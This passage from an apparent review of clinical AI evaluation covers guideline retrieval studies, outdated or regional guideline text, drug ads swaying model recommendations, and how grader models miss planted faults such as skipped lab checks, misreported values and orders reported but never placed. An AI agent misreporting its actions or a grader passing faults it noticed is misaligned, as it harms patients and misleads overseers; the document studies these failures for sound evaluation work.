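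Tracing can also reveal errors that the formula leaves out. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 fictional cases about when to offer the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. They ran a system that retrieved passages from European and American guidelines five times on each case. Its answers matched at least one of the two guidelines in 95.5% of runs. Five junior clinicians' answers did so 62.3% of the time from memory and 74.1% of the time when they could look things up.

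The system got two cases wrong, both in all five runs. One was a 55-year-old man with a normal PSA of 2.8 ng/mL. The retrieved European passage gave 3.0 as the usual threshold and advised repeating the test for a "moderately elevated" result of up to 10. The system treated 2.8 as moderately elevated and recommended a repeat test he didn't need. The search had found everything necessary, so the error was in how the system used the text. The other patient was 72 and had strong risk factors for prostate cancer. A fixed rule in the software excluded him from screening before the model received any guideline text, so neither a better search nor a better model would have helped.

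Tung and colleagues did not test their system without the guidelines, so the study can't show how much retrieval contributed to the 95.5%. All five runs gave the same result, so the figure is effectively 42 of 44 cases.

### CARE-RAG

In *CARE-RAG*, Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) prepared right, noisy and wrong text for the same set of questions. The questions cover Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in which patients write about their trauma. Therapists run the sessions from a manual, so the treatment suits a test of whether models can follow detailed instructions.

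The 33 questions consist of 18 multiple-choice, 10 yes-or-no and 5 open-ended items. One asks whether the trauma has to be a discrete event. For each question the researchers prepared three inputs, which makes 99 test items:

- *Right text:* the three passages that best match the question.
- *Right text with noise:* the same three passages, shuffled together with others that the search returned for misleading versions of the question.
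- *Wrong text:* plausible passages from related parts of the guidelines, without the three right ones. The researchers checked by hand that these did not contain the answer.

Each model gave an answer and a short explanation. Potluri and colleagues scored the multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers for accuracy. A grader model then gave each explanation an inference score from 0 to 1 for how well the retrieved text supported it. They call this "reasoning fidelity", but it measures faithfulness to the source. A model could omit a step of the therapy and still get a perfect score, as long as the text supported the reasoning it gave.

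| Model | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 0.903 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22.2% | 0% | 0.882 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 90% | 0.880 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 80% | 0.839 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 80% | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.4% | 87.5% | 0.745 |

Potluri and colleagues report testing 20 models and list results for 18. Thirteen of these answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but their inference scores ranged from 0.773 to 0.903. The DeepSeek model got most answers wrong and still had the third-highest inference score. It scored 0% on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, so it may have failed to answer in the required format. These results show that accuracy and support from the text need to be measured separately.

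The results are much less informative about right, noisy and wrong text, because the main table does not separate the three conditions. Potluri and colleagues write that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and BioMistral-7B did well even with noisy or misleading text, but they give no figures by condition. The accuracy scores may not even cover all three. Every multiple-choice score is a multiple of 1/18, as if each model had answered 18 questions once instead of three times. Some yes-or-no scores, such as 87.5%, are impossible with 10 or 30 questions, so some models were probably not scored on every item.

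The test also has only ten yes-or-no questions, so a single answer moves the score by 10 points. A psychologist and a psychiatrist who reviewed the answers thought that some errors concerned gray areas. For example, many models suggested that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically give no specific feedback, but they can comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible. The reviewers added that a model might get this question wrong and still respond properly in therapy.

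### How much the right text helps

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the effect of the text itself. It compared each of five models' answers with and without retrieval on 50 questions about the German guideline for cancer of the mouth. The retrieval system put the five best-matching passages in the model's input. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the five models, graded the answers from 1 to 5 and was not told which had used retrieval.

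Retrieval raised accuracy by an average of 0.64 points. Mistral Small 3.2 gained the most, from 3.40 to 4.34. The two models that were strongest without the guideline gained the least. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 4.08 to 4.44 and GPT-5 from 4.18 to 4.48, and neither gain was statistically significant on its own. The share of answers with a false or invented claim fell much more evenly across models, from an average of 42% to 4%, and was 6% or less in every model with retrieval.

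These gains are unlikely to come from the grader's preference for long answers, since retrieval cut the average length from 484 words to 264. But the grader may have recognized the answers that used retrieval. Three surgeons who also rated the answers could tell which were which 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues therefore put more weight on measures that require no judgment, such as how often the search found the right passage (92%). Most of the questions are about the guideline's contents or the strength of a recommendation, and only five describe a patient, so the study mainly tests knowledge of the guideline rather than the ability to apply it.

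The team also gave one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, exactly the right section, and its score rose to 4.96 with no false claims. With ordinary retrieval, it scored 4.44. The formula gives about 4.9 for ordinary retrieval if the search found the right passage 92% of the time and the model used it equally well each time. Finding one right passage was apparently not enough, either because the other passages distracted the model or because the answer needed information the search had not found.

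*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study from November 2026, covers far more conditions and cases. It uses BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with a separate document on each topic. The researchers used a Gemini model to turn these documents into 3,200 patient scenarios, 800 each on differential diagnosis (listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms), investigations, treatment and complications. Seven Gemini models then wrote care plans. The table shows the share of plans the grader rated as adherent for the weakest and strongest models.

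| Guideline text | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Live web search | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Up to five full documents chosen by the model | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts chosen by the model | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The exact document | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The exact excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Live web search barely helped either model. The search used one batch of queries and the top two results for each, so a more persistent search might do better. The scenarios also come from the US edition, and the models probably already know American guidance well.

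All seven models did better with excerpts than with full documents. A full document covers many kinds of patients, and a model can follow advice meant for a different group. One scenario describes a patient with back pain and weakness in the foot, which call for an immediate MRI scan. Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most runs when given the excerpt, but usually put it off when given the full document because it wrongly applied a rule about uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. The weakest model scored 78.5% with excerpts it had chosen itself and 77.5% with the full text of the right document, so for that model, using excerpts mattered about as much as finding the right document.

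Shortening a document can remove a required step. In a scenario about Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model was asked for investigations, so the excerpt came from that section. The model ordered all the right scans but left out the antibiotics, which appear only under treatment. With the full document, it included them. A developer who splits a protocol into passages should therefore keep each action with its conditions and checks. If the potassium dose table and the kidney limit are in separate passages, the search may return only the table.

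Searches did worst when the disease was still unknown. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose documents from a list of 354 titles and included the right one for 97.3% of treatment scenarios, 88.8% of investigations and 88.0% of complications, but only 56.1% of differential diagnoses. A clinician who doesn't yet know the diagnosis can't tell the system which guideline to open. Failed searches matter less here because the models did relatively well on differential diagnosis without any text (in the formula, *r* is low but *a*₀ is high). On treatment, where the models depended more on the text, the search nearly always found it, and a single average for the whole system would hide both patterns.

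When the researchers raised the limit on retrieved documents from one to nine, the search found the right document more often, but that document's average share of the results fell from 58.3% to 19.2%. Adherence hardly improved beyond a limit of three.

These figures also test the formula. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right document in about 83% of cases overall. With *a*₁ at 92.4% and *a*₀ at 83.1%, the formula predicts 90.8%, and the actual result was 88.9%. The extra documents probably caused the shortfall, though the searches may also have failed on harder cases.

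The 96.2% is close to an upper limit, because the exact excerpt is the same structured summary the researchers used to generate the scenario and its answer key. No hospital's search will find text that fits a case so closely. Google also used its own models at every stage. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded all the plans, including its own, so the absolute scores may be too high. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because the model writing the plans and the grader stayed the same. The researchers instructed the grader to accept plans that omit many secondary tests and routine preventive measures. "Adherent" therefore means that a plan got the main points right, which is a looser standard than step fidelity.

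### Outdated editions and other regions

Google's researchers also wrote 630 scenarios in which a recent guideline update changes the right answer. One patient is a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Older US guidance recommended only lifestyle changes for him, because it reserved drugs for patients with his blood pressure whose risk was at least 10%. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now get medication.

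Without any text, the seven models followed the new guidance in 70.9% of these scenarios on average. Web search added 4.6 points and the updated document added 15.0. With the outdated document, every model scored well below its result without text. A hospital that leaves an old edition in its index may therefore get worse answers for patients affected by an update than it would without retrieval. The scenarios concentrate on these patients by design, so the losses across all patients would be smaller.

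Another 731 pairs of scenarios place the same patient in the US and abroad. One patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low cardiovascular risk. The US edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for nearly everyone with diabetes at her age. The international edition, which follows British guidance here, doesn't routinely recommend one at her level of risk. Without any guideline text, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. They sometimes used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, while applying American criteria.

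Giving the models the right regional document raised their scores on the international versions by 18.9 points and halved the gap with the US versions to 5.4 points. Even so, they averaged only 77.0% on the international versions and 82.4% on the US ones. Adherence fell sharply when they got a US document for an international version, or the reverse.

Models can also follow an old edition when nobody has supplied one, because they learned it in training. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim against passages retrieved from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed. The researchers audited all 606 claims that failed the first check. Of these, 37 followed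 a different edition, 284 were real errors, 50 agreed with other medical sources, and 235 were correct but wrongly rejected by the checker.

This arrangement uses retrieval to check answers instead of to write them, but it depends on the search just as much. Masimov and colleagues compared four versions of the search over three runs each, using a list of 59 distinct errors that a physician had confirmed:

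| Search | Errors caught in at least one run | Share of flagged claims that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Large passages, such as whole tables | 42 of 59 | 44.7% |
| Small passages, such as single recommendations | 42 of 59 | 46.8% |
| Small passages from the right guideline only | 43 of 59 | 45.2% |
| Small passages from the right section only | 47 of 59 | 50.6% |

Using smaller passages alone did not catch more of the errors. Limiting the search to the right section helped somewhat, but the researchers already knew which section each question came from, and a system in actual use would have to work that out. Random variation between runs mattered more than any of these choices. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

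After the rewriting, 1.7% of final answers still contained a real error that the checker had flagged. The rewriting had introduced 35% of those errors, often because the checker had rejected a correct claim. The 1.7% excludes errors that the checker missed. The physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the results implied that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Each answer had roughly seven accepted claims, so the share of answers with an error is probably much higher than 1.7%, although the estimate is imprecise.

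### When the supplied guideline is wrong

A model that closely follows an outdated protocol will score well on faithfulness to the source. Suppose the patient with a kidney function of 18 is in the test, and the search returns the withdrawn potassium protocol with its limit of 15. The model replies:

> Potassium is 3.1 mEq/L. Kidney function is 18 mL/min, above the limit of 15. Order 60 mEq of potassium chloride by mouth and repeat the test tomorrow morning.

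The outdated protocol and the chart support every word of the reply, and all four steps appear in the right sequence. The reply is still wrong because the current protocol requires a call to the physician. A reply that called the physician would have been safer for the patient but less faithful to the text it was given. Averaging faithfulness scores over right and wrong text makes little sense, because a high score is good when the text is right and dangerous when it is wrong.

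A supporting source also makes a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's advice. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but 35% of the time if it had one. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they accepted the correction 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. Physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so some of the difference may reflect how plausible the advice seemed. Even so, a clinician who sees the potassium order above next to a matching quotation from the hospital's own protocol has little reason to doubt it.

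Hospitals supply protocols so that a model will use local rules instead of its general knowledge, which is a reason for it not to fall back on that knowledge whenever the text looks wrong. Vanderbilt's two potassium documents have kidney limits of 20 and 30 mL/min, and a model could not work out from medical knowledge which one applies on a particular ward. Hospitals also could not steer a model that overrode any limit it found unusual. Google's researchers therefore point out a good side to the losses from outdated text, which show that models do follow the text they receive.

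It makes more sense for the model to check what it can, such as whether the date, region and patient group in the passage match the case. If they don't, or if the text conflicts with what the model knows about a serious risk, it should describe the problem and ask the clinician to confirm before anyone acts on the order. If the model silently follows or replaces the text, the clinician won't know there was a choice.

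The model can do this only if the passage contains the necessary information. Splitting a document into passages can separate a dose table from the title page with the edition date, so developers should attach the date and region to every passage. The reply above gives no sign that the model could have known the protocol was withdrawn. The hospital is responsible for removing old editions from the index, and doing so is more reliable than hoping the model will notice that they are outdated.

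Evaluators can test the two safeguards separately by supplying the outdated edition with and without a visible withdrawal notice. If the model orders potassium despite the notice, the model is at fault, but if it does so only when the notice is missing, the fault lies in the index. These cases need their own scoring rule. For example, a model could pass by calling the physician or questioning the edition, and fail by ordering 60 mEq, even if the supplied text clearly supports that order. Evaluators should also test the same patients with the current protocol, because a model that questions every guideline would pass the outdated cases but be useless on the ward.

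Text can also change a model's answer without making it wrong. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, which Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Ad-verse Effects*. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, either alone or just after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

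The ads did not clearly increase recommendations for unsuitable drugs. They often shifted the models' choice from one clinically appropriate treatment to another. An adherence score would miss much of this effect because the guideline allows either drug. In a sample of written answers, the models mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time. The researchers detected the effect by running each case with and without the ad, and a hospital whose system searches the open web could do the same with the pages it retrieves.

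## Checking that the grader notices missing steps

Chen and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Google's researchers used grader models to score their benchmarks. If a grader overlooks a missing kidney check, the model that skipped it gets full marks, and nobody can tell from the score. Evaluators therefore need to test the grader on outputs with missing steps before they use its scores.

### Why agreement with clinicians is not enough

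Large tests use graders because clinicians can't read all the responses. Tan and colleagues collected 514,480 responses from eight models. The review *Artificial Authority* describes an experiment in which a grader took 22 seconds to score a summary of a patient's record, while physicians took about 10 minutes. At 10 minutes each, scoring the 514,480 responses would take one clinician more than 40 years of full-time work.

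A grader can agree closely with clinicians and still miss every omission. Researchers usually defend a grader by showing this kind of agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader of AI answers to surgical patients' questions agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 replies to potassium cases and fail 300 of them, 250 for a wrong dose and 50 for a missing kidney check. A grader that fails only the 250 replies with a wrong dose agrees with the clinicians on 950 replies, or 95%, with a kappa of 0.875.

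Real graders have a similar problem. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), six downloadable models graded German clinical texts. One task was to find errors in letters to cancer patients. The graders' median agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was about 0.84, but the share of harmful content they caught ranged from 13% to 90%. A hospital choosing a grader by agreement would have rejected the one that caught the most, because its agreement was the lowest, at 0.52, probably because it also flagged many passages that the experts accepted.

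### Paired discrimination

A grader's sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs it flags, is not enough either. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested graders on a simulated customer-support agent. One small grader caught 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 correct ones.

Mohammadi's solution is to make each faulty run from a correct one. The researcher copies a correct run, introduces a single error, and has the grader judge the original and the copy separately. Then:

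Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A perfect grader scores 1. A grader that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random scores about 0, as the small grader did.

### Errors planted in a simulated health record

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used this method on agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated health record. The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a benchmark with 300 physician-written tasks and the records of 100 de-identified patients. Only three of the tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 in which a patient needs potassium or magnesium.

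Two agents attempted every task twice, for 1,260 runs in total. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The grader is a program that compares answers with a key and applies rules to the orders the agent submits. The checker also verifies that the agent looked up the required laboratory result before ordering. Ghafouri scripted runs where the agents had produced no suitable one, including 32 of the 34 runs with medication orders. This gave 193 correct runs.

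Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error each. Copies with a skipped check kept the order but lacked the laboratory lookup, much like a potassium order without a kidney check. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as rearranged fields. Six downloadable grader models judged all the runs, with varying amounts of information. The table gives their average results when the models were told to check each step.

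| What the graders saw | Paired discrimination, same final answer | Paired discrimination, changed final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

As expected, graders given only the answer could not detect faults that left it unchanged. But they also flagged more than half of the correct runs (56% when asked for an overall judgment instead of a check of each step). Giving graders the agent's actions helped, and adding the record's responses helped by about the same amount. Without those responses, a grader can check that the agent ordered potassium but not whether the patient's level was low.

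When the grader saw everything, paired discrimination across all the faults was 0.75. Showing it the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result and lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Evaluators who have a full log of actions and responses may do better to leave the reasoning out.

The next table compares the two rule-based programs with a majority vote of the six grader models, which had the full record.

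| Error | Faulty runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of grader models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
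| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. It examines the orders an agent submits, and deleting a lookup doesn't change them.

The majority vote was weakest on misreported values. Some graders noticed the error but still gave a verdict of "safe". Ghafouri reviewed the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the grader acknowledged that the value contradicted the record.

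The checker and the majority vote together caught 97% of the faults without using the benchmark's answer key. The checker caught every error of five types, and the vote caught every wrong unit and wrong code, so the dozen or so faults both missed must all have been misreported values. Adding more grader models helps less. The vote of six raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single grader, because the graders tended to miss the same errors. Medical training did not prevent missed errors either. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, was the only grader to miss any of the nine tenfold overdoses, and it missed four.

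The checker caught every skipped check, which is unsurprising because one of its rules tests for that omission. The study included correct runs only if the checker passed them, so it can't show how often the checker raises false alarms. It does show that a simple program can reliably enforce a check once someone has written the rule.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. When Mohammadi planted errors that made a run stop too early, a grader that saw every step flagged 44 of 50. The same grader flagged only 6 of 13 runs in which a real agent had stopped early. Ghafouri's tasks were short, with at most eight rounds of actions, and each faulty run contained a single error.

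### How many warnings are real

Skipped checks were rare in the unmodified runs. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 that passed the benchmark's grader. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that justified this. When skipped checks are this rare, most warnings from even a good grader are false.

Let *p* be the share of runs that are faulty, *s* the grader's sensitivity, and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of correct runs it flags. Then:

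Share of warnings that are real = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Gemma 3 27B, which tied for the best paired discrimination among the six graders, had a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 3%. In 10,000 runs, that would mean:

| | 1% of runs faulty | 5% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty runs flagged | 85 | 425 |
| Correct runs flagged | 297 | 285 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 22% | 60% |

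Ghafouri reports 25% and 63% for the strongest grader. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the formula gives the same figures with a false alarm rate of 2.6% (five in 193 correct runs).

If 1% of replies lack a required step, about three of every four warnings from Gemma are false, and a nurse who has to check them all may soon stop reading them. A more sensitive grader can make this worse. The largest of the six, gpt-oss 120B, caught 96% of the faults but also flagged 14% of correct runs, so only 6% of its warnings would be real at a fault rate of 1%, and 27% at a fault rate of 5%. False warnings are much less of a problem in a benchmark where models often skip steps. If 40% of replies lack a required step, 95% of Gemma's warnings are real.

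False alarms also distort the overall score. With 1% of runs faulty, Gemma would flag 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines graders of transaction agents, points to a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

Estimated true rate = (share of runs flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here the correction gives (0.0382 − 0.03) ÷ (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.01, the correct answer. But the result depends heavily on *f* when errors are rare. Setting *f* to 2.6% instead of 3% raises the estimate from 1% to 1.5%. The correction also can't identify which of the flagged runs are faulty.

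Measuring the false-alarm rate *f* precisely takes many correct runs. Mohammadi's best grader raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs are faulty, the share of its warnings that are real could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Graders do much worse when they have to find something missing from a long text. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by making 500 pairs of notes like those AI scribes draft from consultations. In 298 pairs, one note lacks a fact from the consultation transcript, such as an allergy. In the other 202, one note contains an added or altered fact. The graders read the transcript with each note.

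The main measure is the share of pairs in which the grader gives the flawed note a lower score than the correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing would therefore score 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for paired discrimination as Ghafouri calculates it. Eight grader designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a grader sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best of the designs that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

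Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission, unlike an invented fact, gives the grader no sentence to compare with the transcript. They tried asking about completeness, changing the answer format, averaging eight answers, rewording the prompt and having a program optimize it. The most effective rewording told the grader to report omissions. It raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms, but the grader still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Most of the other changes raised or lowered how often the graders flagged complete and incomplete notes alike.

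Changing the task worked better. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another step grades their severity, and a grader checks whether each fact is in the note. The system flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of complete notes. The other method uses a single prompt that tells a model to list the facts and check them, and lets it reason as it does so. It caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of complete notes, at about a tenth of the cost per note. For critical omissions, the first method caught 39.7% and the second caught 58.9%.

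Giving an ordinary grader the list but still asking for one overall score produced about a third of the improvement, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact produced the rest. Averaging those verdicts hid many omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On one set of notes, at a false alarm rate of 2.1%, averaging caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

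For a clinical protocol, the reference path already lists the required steps. An evaluator can ask the grader four questions, one for each step of the potassium protocol, instead of asking whether the reply follows the protocol, and fail the reply if a critical step is missing. A short list may also partly explain why Ghafouri's graders did so much better on skipped checks. They had brief tasks and a log of actions, whereas a consultation contains dozens of facts that might belong in the note.

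When the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the system with separate verdicts caught none of 57 omissions, and the single prompt caught four. Some of these notes may be good enough for a careful reader. A similar weakness could be serious for protocols, though, because a reply can mention the kidney result without applying the limit. The system with separate verdicts was also worse than the ordinary designs at detecting invented facts, so evaluators would need another grader for those.

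Both methods raised more false alarms on real notes. When Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from commercial scribes, the false alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the separate verdicts and 44.2% for the single prompt. A stricter cutoff lowered the single prompt's rate to 5.2%, and at that cutoff it caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that an earlier review had missed. The researchers build evaluation tools commercially, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are documentation failures. The weakness of ordinary graders is better established than the exact benefit of the new methods, because that weakness appeared in nearly every design and in a second family of models.

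### Validating a grader before using its scores

A hospital can test a grader on its own protocol in five steps.

1. *Fix the grader.* It should come from a different model family than the model it will score. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, warn that models with the same training data can share gaps in knowledge, so that neither recognizes an error. The hospital should record the exact version, prompt and settings, and keep the cases used to refine the prompt apart from those used to test it. One of Fox and colleagues' optimized prompts gained 5.2 points on the cases used to select it but did 2.3 points worse than the original on new cases.

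2. *Seed omissions.* Clinicians confirm a set of correct outputs, and the evaluator deletes one step from each copy. For the potassium protocol, some copies lose the kidney check but keep the dose, and others lose the repeat test. Some should have every step but put the kidney check after the dose, because most of the graders that Li and colleagues tested on surgical plans often approved steps in the wrong order. The evaluator then calculates paired discrimination separately for each step. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. Ghafouri's majority vote caught 36 of 38 skipped checks, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%.

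3. *Make harmless edits.* Other copies might reverse the potassium and kidney checks, express a step in different words or add a sentence of background. A grader that fails these copies is reacting to style or to the printed order. The scoping review proposes that scores should vary by less than 5% when the same content appears in a different order, and that their correlation with length should be below 0.2. Its authors present these limits as starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks.

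4. *Compare with clinicians on real outputs.* Two clinicians independently label a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the grader passed, since reviewing only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. Sensitivity and false alarms should be reported for each critical step, alongside any overall agreement. If omissions are rare, the clinicians will need a large sample or extra cases in which omissions are more likely. Many published graders have had much less scrutiny. Of the 49 healthcare studies in the scoping review, 13 involved no human experts, and the median in the other 36 was three.

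5. *Repeat the runs.* The grader scores the same outputs several times, and again after any change to the model or the software that runs it. Ghafouri's graders gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time when they judged a run again. But when Mohammadi reran a grader that saw only the final reply on a newer version of the software, it repeated just 289 of 400 verdicts, even though the model and the instructions were the same. None of the 49 studies tested whether a grader's scores stay stable over time. Consistency is no proof of accuracy, either, because a grader can miss the same step every time.

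With these results and an estimate of how often the model skips each step, the hospital can calculate how many warnings will be real and whether staff have time to review them all. If the grader often misses a critical step, the hospital needs another way to check for that step. A program can search an agent's log to see whether it retrieved a kidney result before ordering potassium. A clinician may have to read written replies.

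## What to change when a model skips steps

A missing kidney check can have several causes, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, a better search won't help a model that had the potassium protocol but misapplied the limit. The evaluator has to find the cause before changing the system.

### Finding the cause

| Failure | In the potassium protocol | How to confirm it | Repair to try first |
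|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline not found | The model never received the current protocol | Supply the right passage, and the error disappears | Fix the index or the search |
| Wrong branch chosen | The model follows the steps for healthy kidneys when the patient's are failing | Supply the relevant facts as a short list, and the error remains | Ask one question at a time, or let a program follow the branches |
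| Step omitted | Neither the output nor the log shows a kidney check | Change only the kidney result, and the order stays the same | Block the order until the log shows the check |
| Threshold misapplied | The model treats 18 mL/min as acceptable when the limit is 20 | Try several values, and the errors cluster near the limit | Let a program compare the numbers |

Some results point to other causes. If giving the model a short list of facts removes the error, the model had misread the chart. If changing the kidney result changes the order, the model used the result but left it out of the reply, so requiring a line for it in the output may be enough.

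The easiest fix is to put the right guideline in the input, preferably as an excerpt rather than the full document. This often isn't enough, as MedGUIDE showed when it gave models the correct decision tree.

It is easier to find where a system went wrong if it records each step of its work. Lu and colleagues give the example of a patient who had already had a lung tumor removed and had cancer in one nearby lymph node. One of the systems they tested overlooked the lymph node and so got the cancer's stage wrong, but it still named the right drug. Checking only the drug would have missed the error, which showed up in the record of how the system had read the patient's case.

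### Asking one question at a time

If a model skips steps, a program can take it through the guideline's decisions in order. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) did this with guidelines on headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. A language model drafts a decision tree from the guideline, and people correct it. A program then starts at the root and asks GPT-4o a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has a sudden, severe "thunderclap" headache. The answer determines the next question. Where the guideline requires two of three features, the program asks about each one separately and counts the yes answers itself. It logs every question and answer.

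The model can't skip a question on its path, but a wrong answer can end the path early. Deng and colleagues found that their system consistently took fewer steps than the guideline prescribed. Whether the method fails safely depends on the tree. The guidelines they used put the most urgent signs first, so a mistaken "yes" usually leads to an unnecessary referral. In the potassium protocol, a mistaken "no" to "Is kidney function below 20?" leads straight to a dose.

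In 323 invented vignettes, the system referred every patient who needed a referral. This was easy to achieve for back pain and prostate cancer, because all 99 back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed one. For headache, the reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system also referred 21 or 22 of the 30 patients who didn't need it. The system was worse at choosing the exact action, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer.

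Much of the difficulty was in reading the notes. The system had trouble with phrases such as "denies neurological deficits" and with distinguishing a first episode of back pain from pain that had not improved after several weeks. It did better on prostate cancer, where most decisions depend on a laboratory value. The potassium protocol is more like the prostate cancer guideline.

The study compared only the number of steps taken with the number prescribed, so it offers limited evidence on whether the model followed the right steps. It also did not compare the method with GPT-4o reading the same guidelines without the tree, so we don't know how much the questions helped. The method needs at least one model call per question, and someone has to check the tree again whenever the guideline changes. The automatic drafts sometimes had the wrong number of required criteria or handled time limits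 badly.

### Letting a program apply the rules

Another approach limits the model to reading the patient's data and gives the guideline's logic to a program. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* does this for British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer. Claude Opus 4.5 converts the text in three stages:

1. It lists the relevant items, such as symptoms, scans and procedures.
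2. It defines relations for them, such as "have" and "offer".
3. It writes rules that use both. One rule, put into words, is "offer a pancreatic CT scan if the patient has obstructive jaundice."

The model extracts the facts from a patient's description, and a logic program uses the rules to work out which recommendations apply. People can inspect and correct the output of each stage, and they can trace every recommendation to a rule.

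Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text and sorted them into five categories: correct, incorrect, missing key information, containing invented content, or not translated. Invented content was rare. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The system also consistently mishandled an instruction to offer a CT scan *before* draining the bile duct. It didn't represent the drainage as a separate action, so a program running that rule could not enforce the order.

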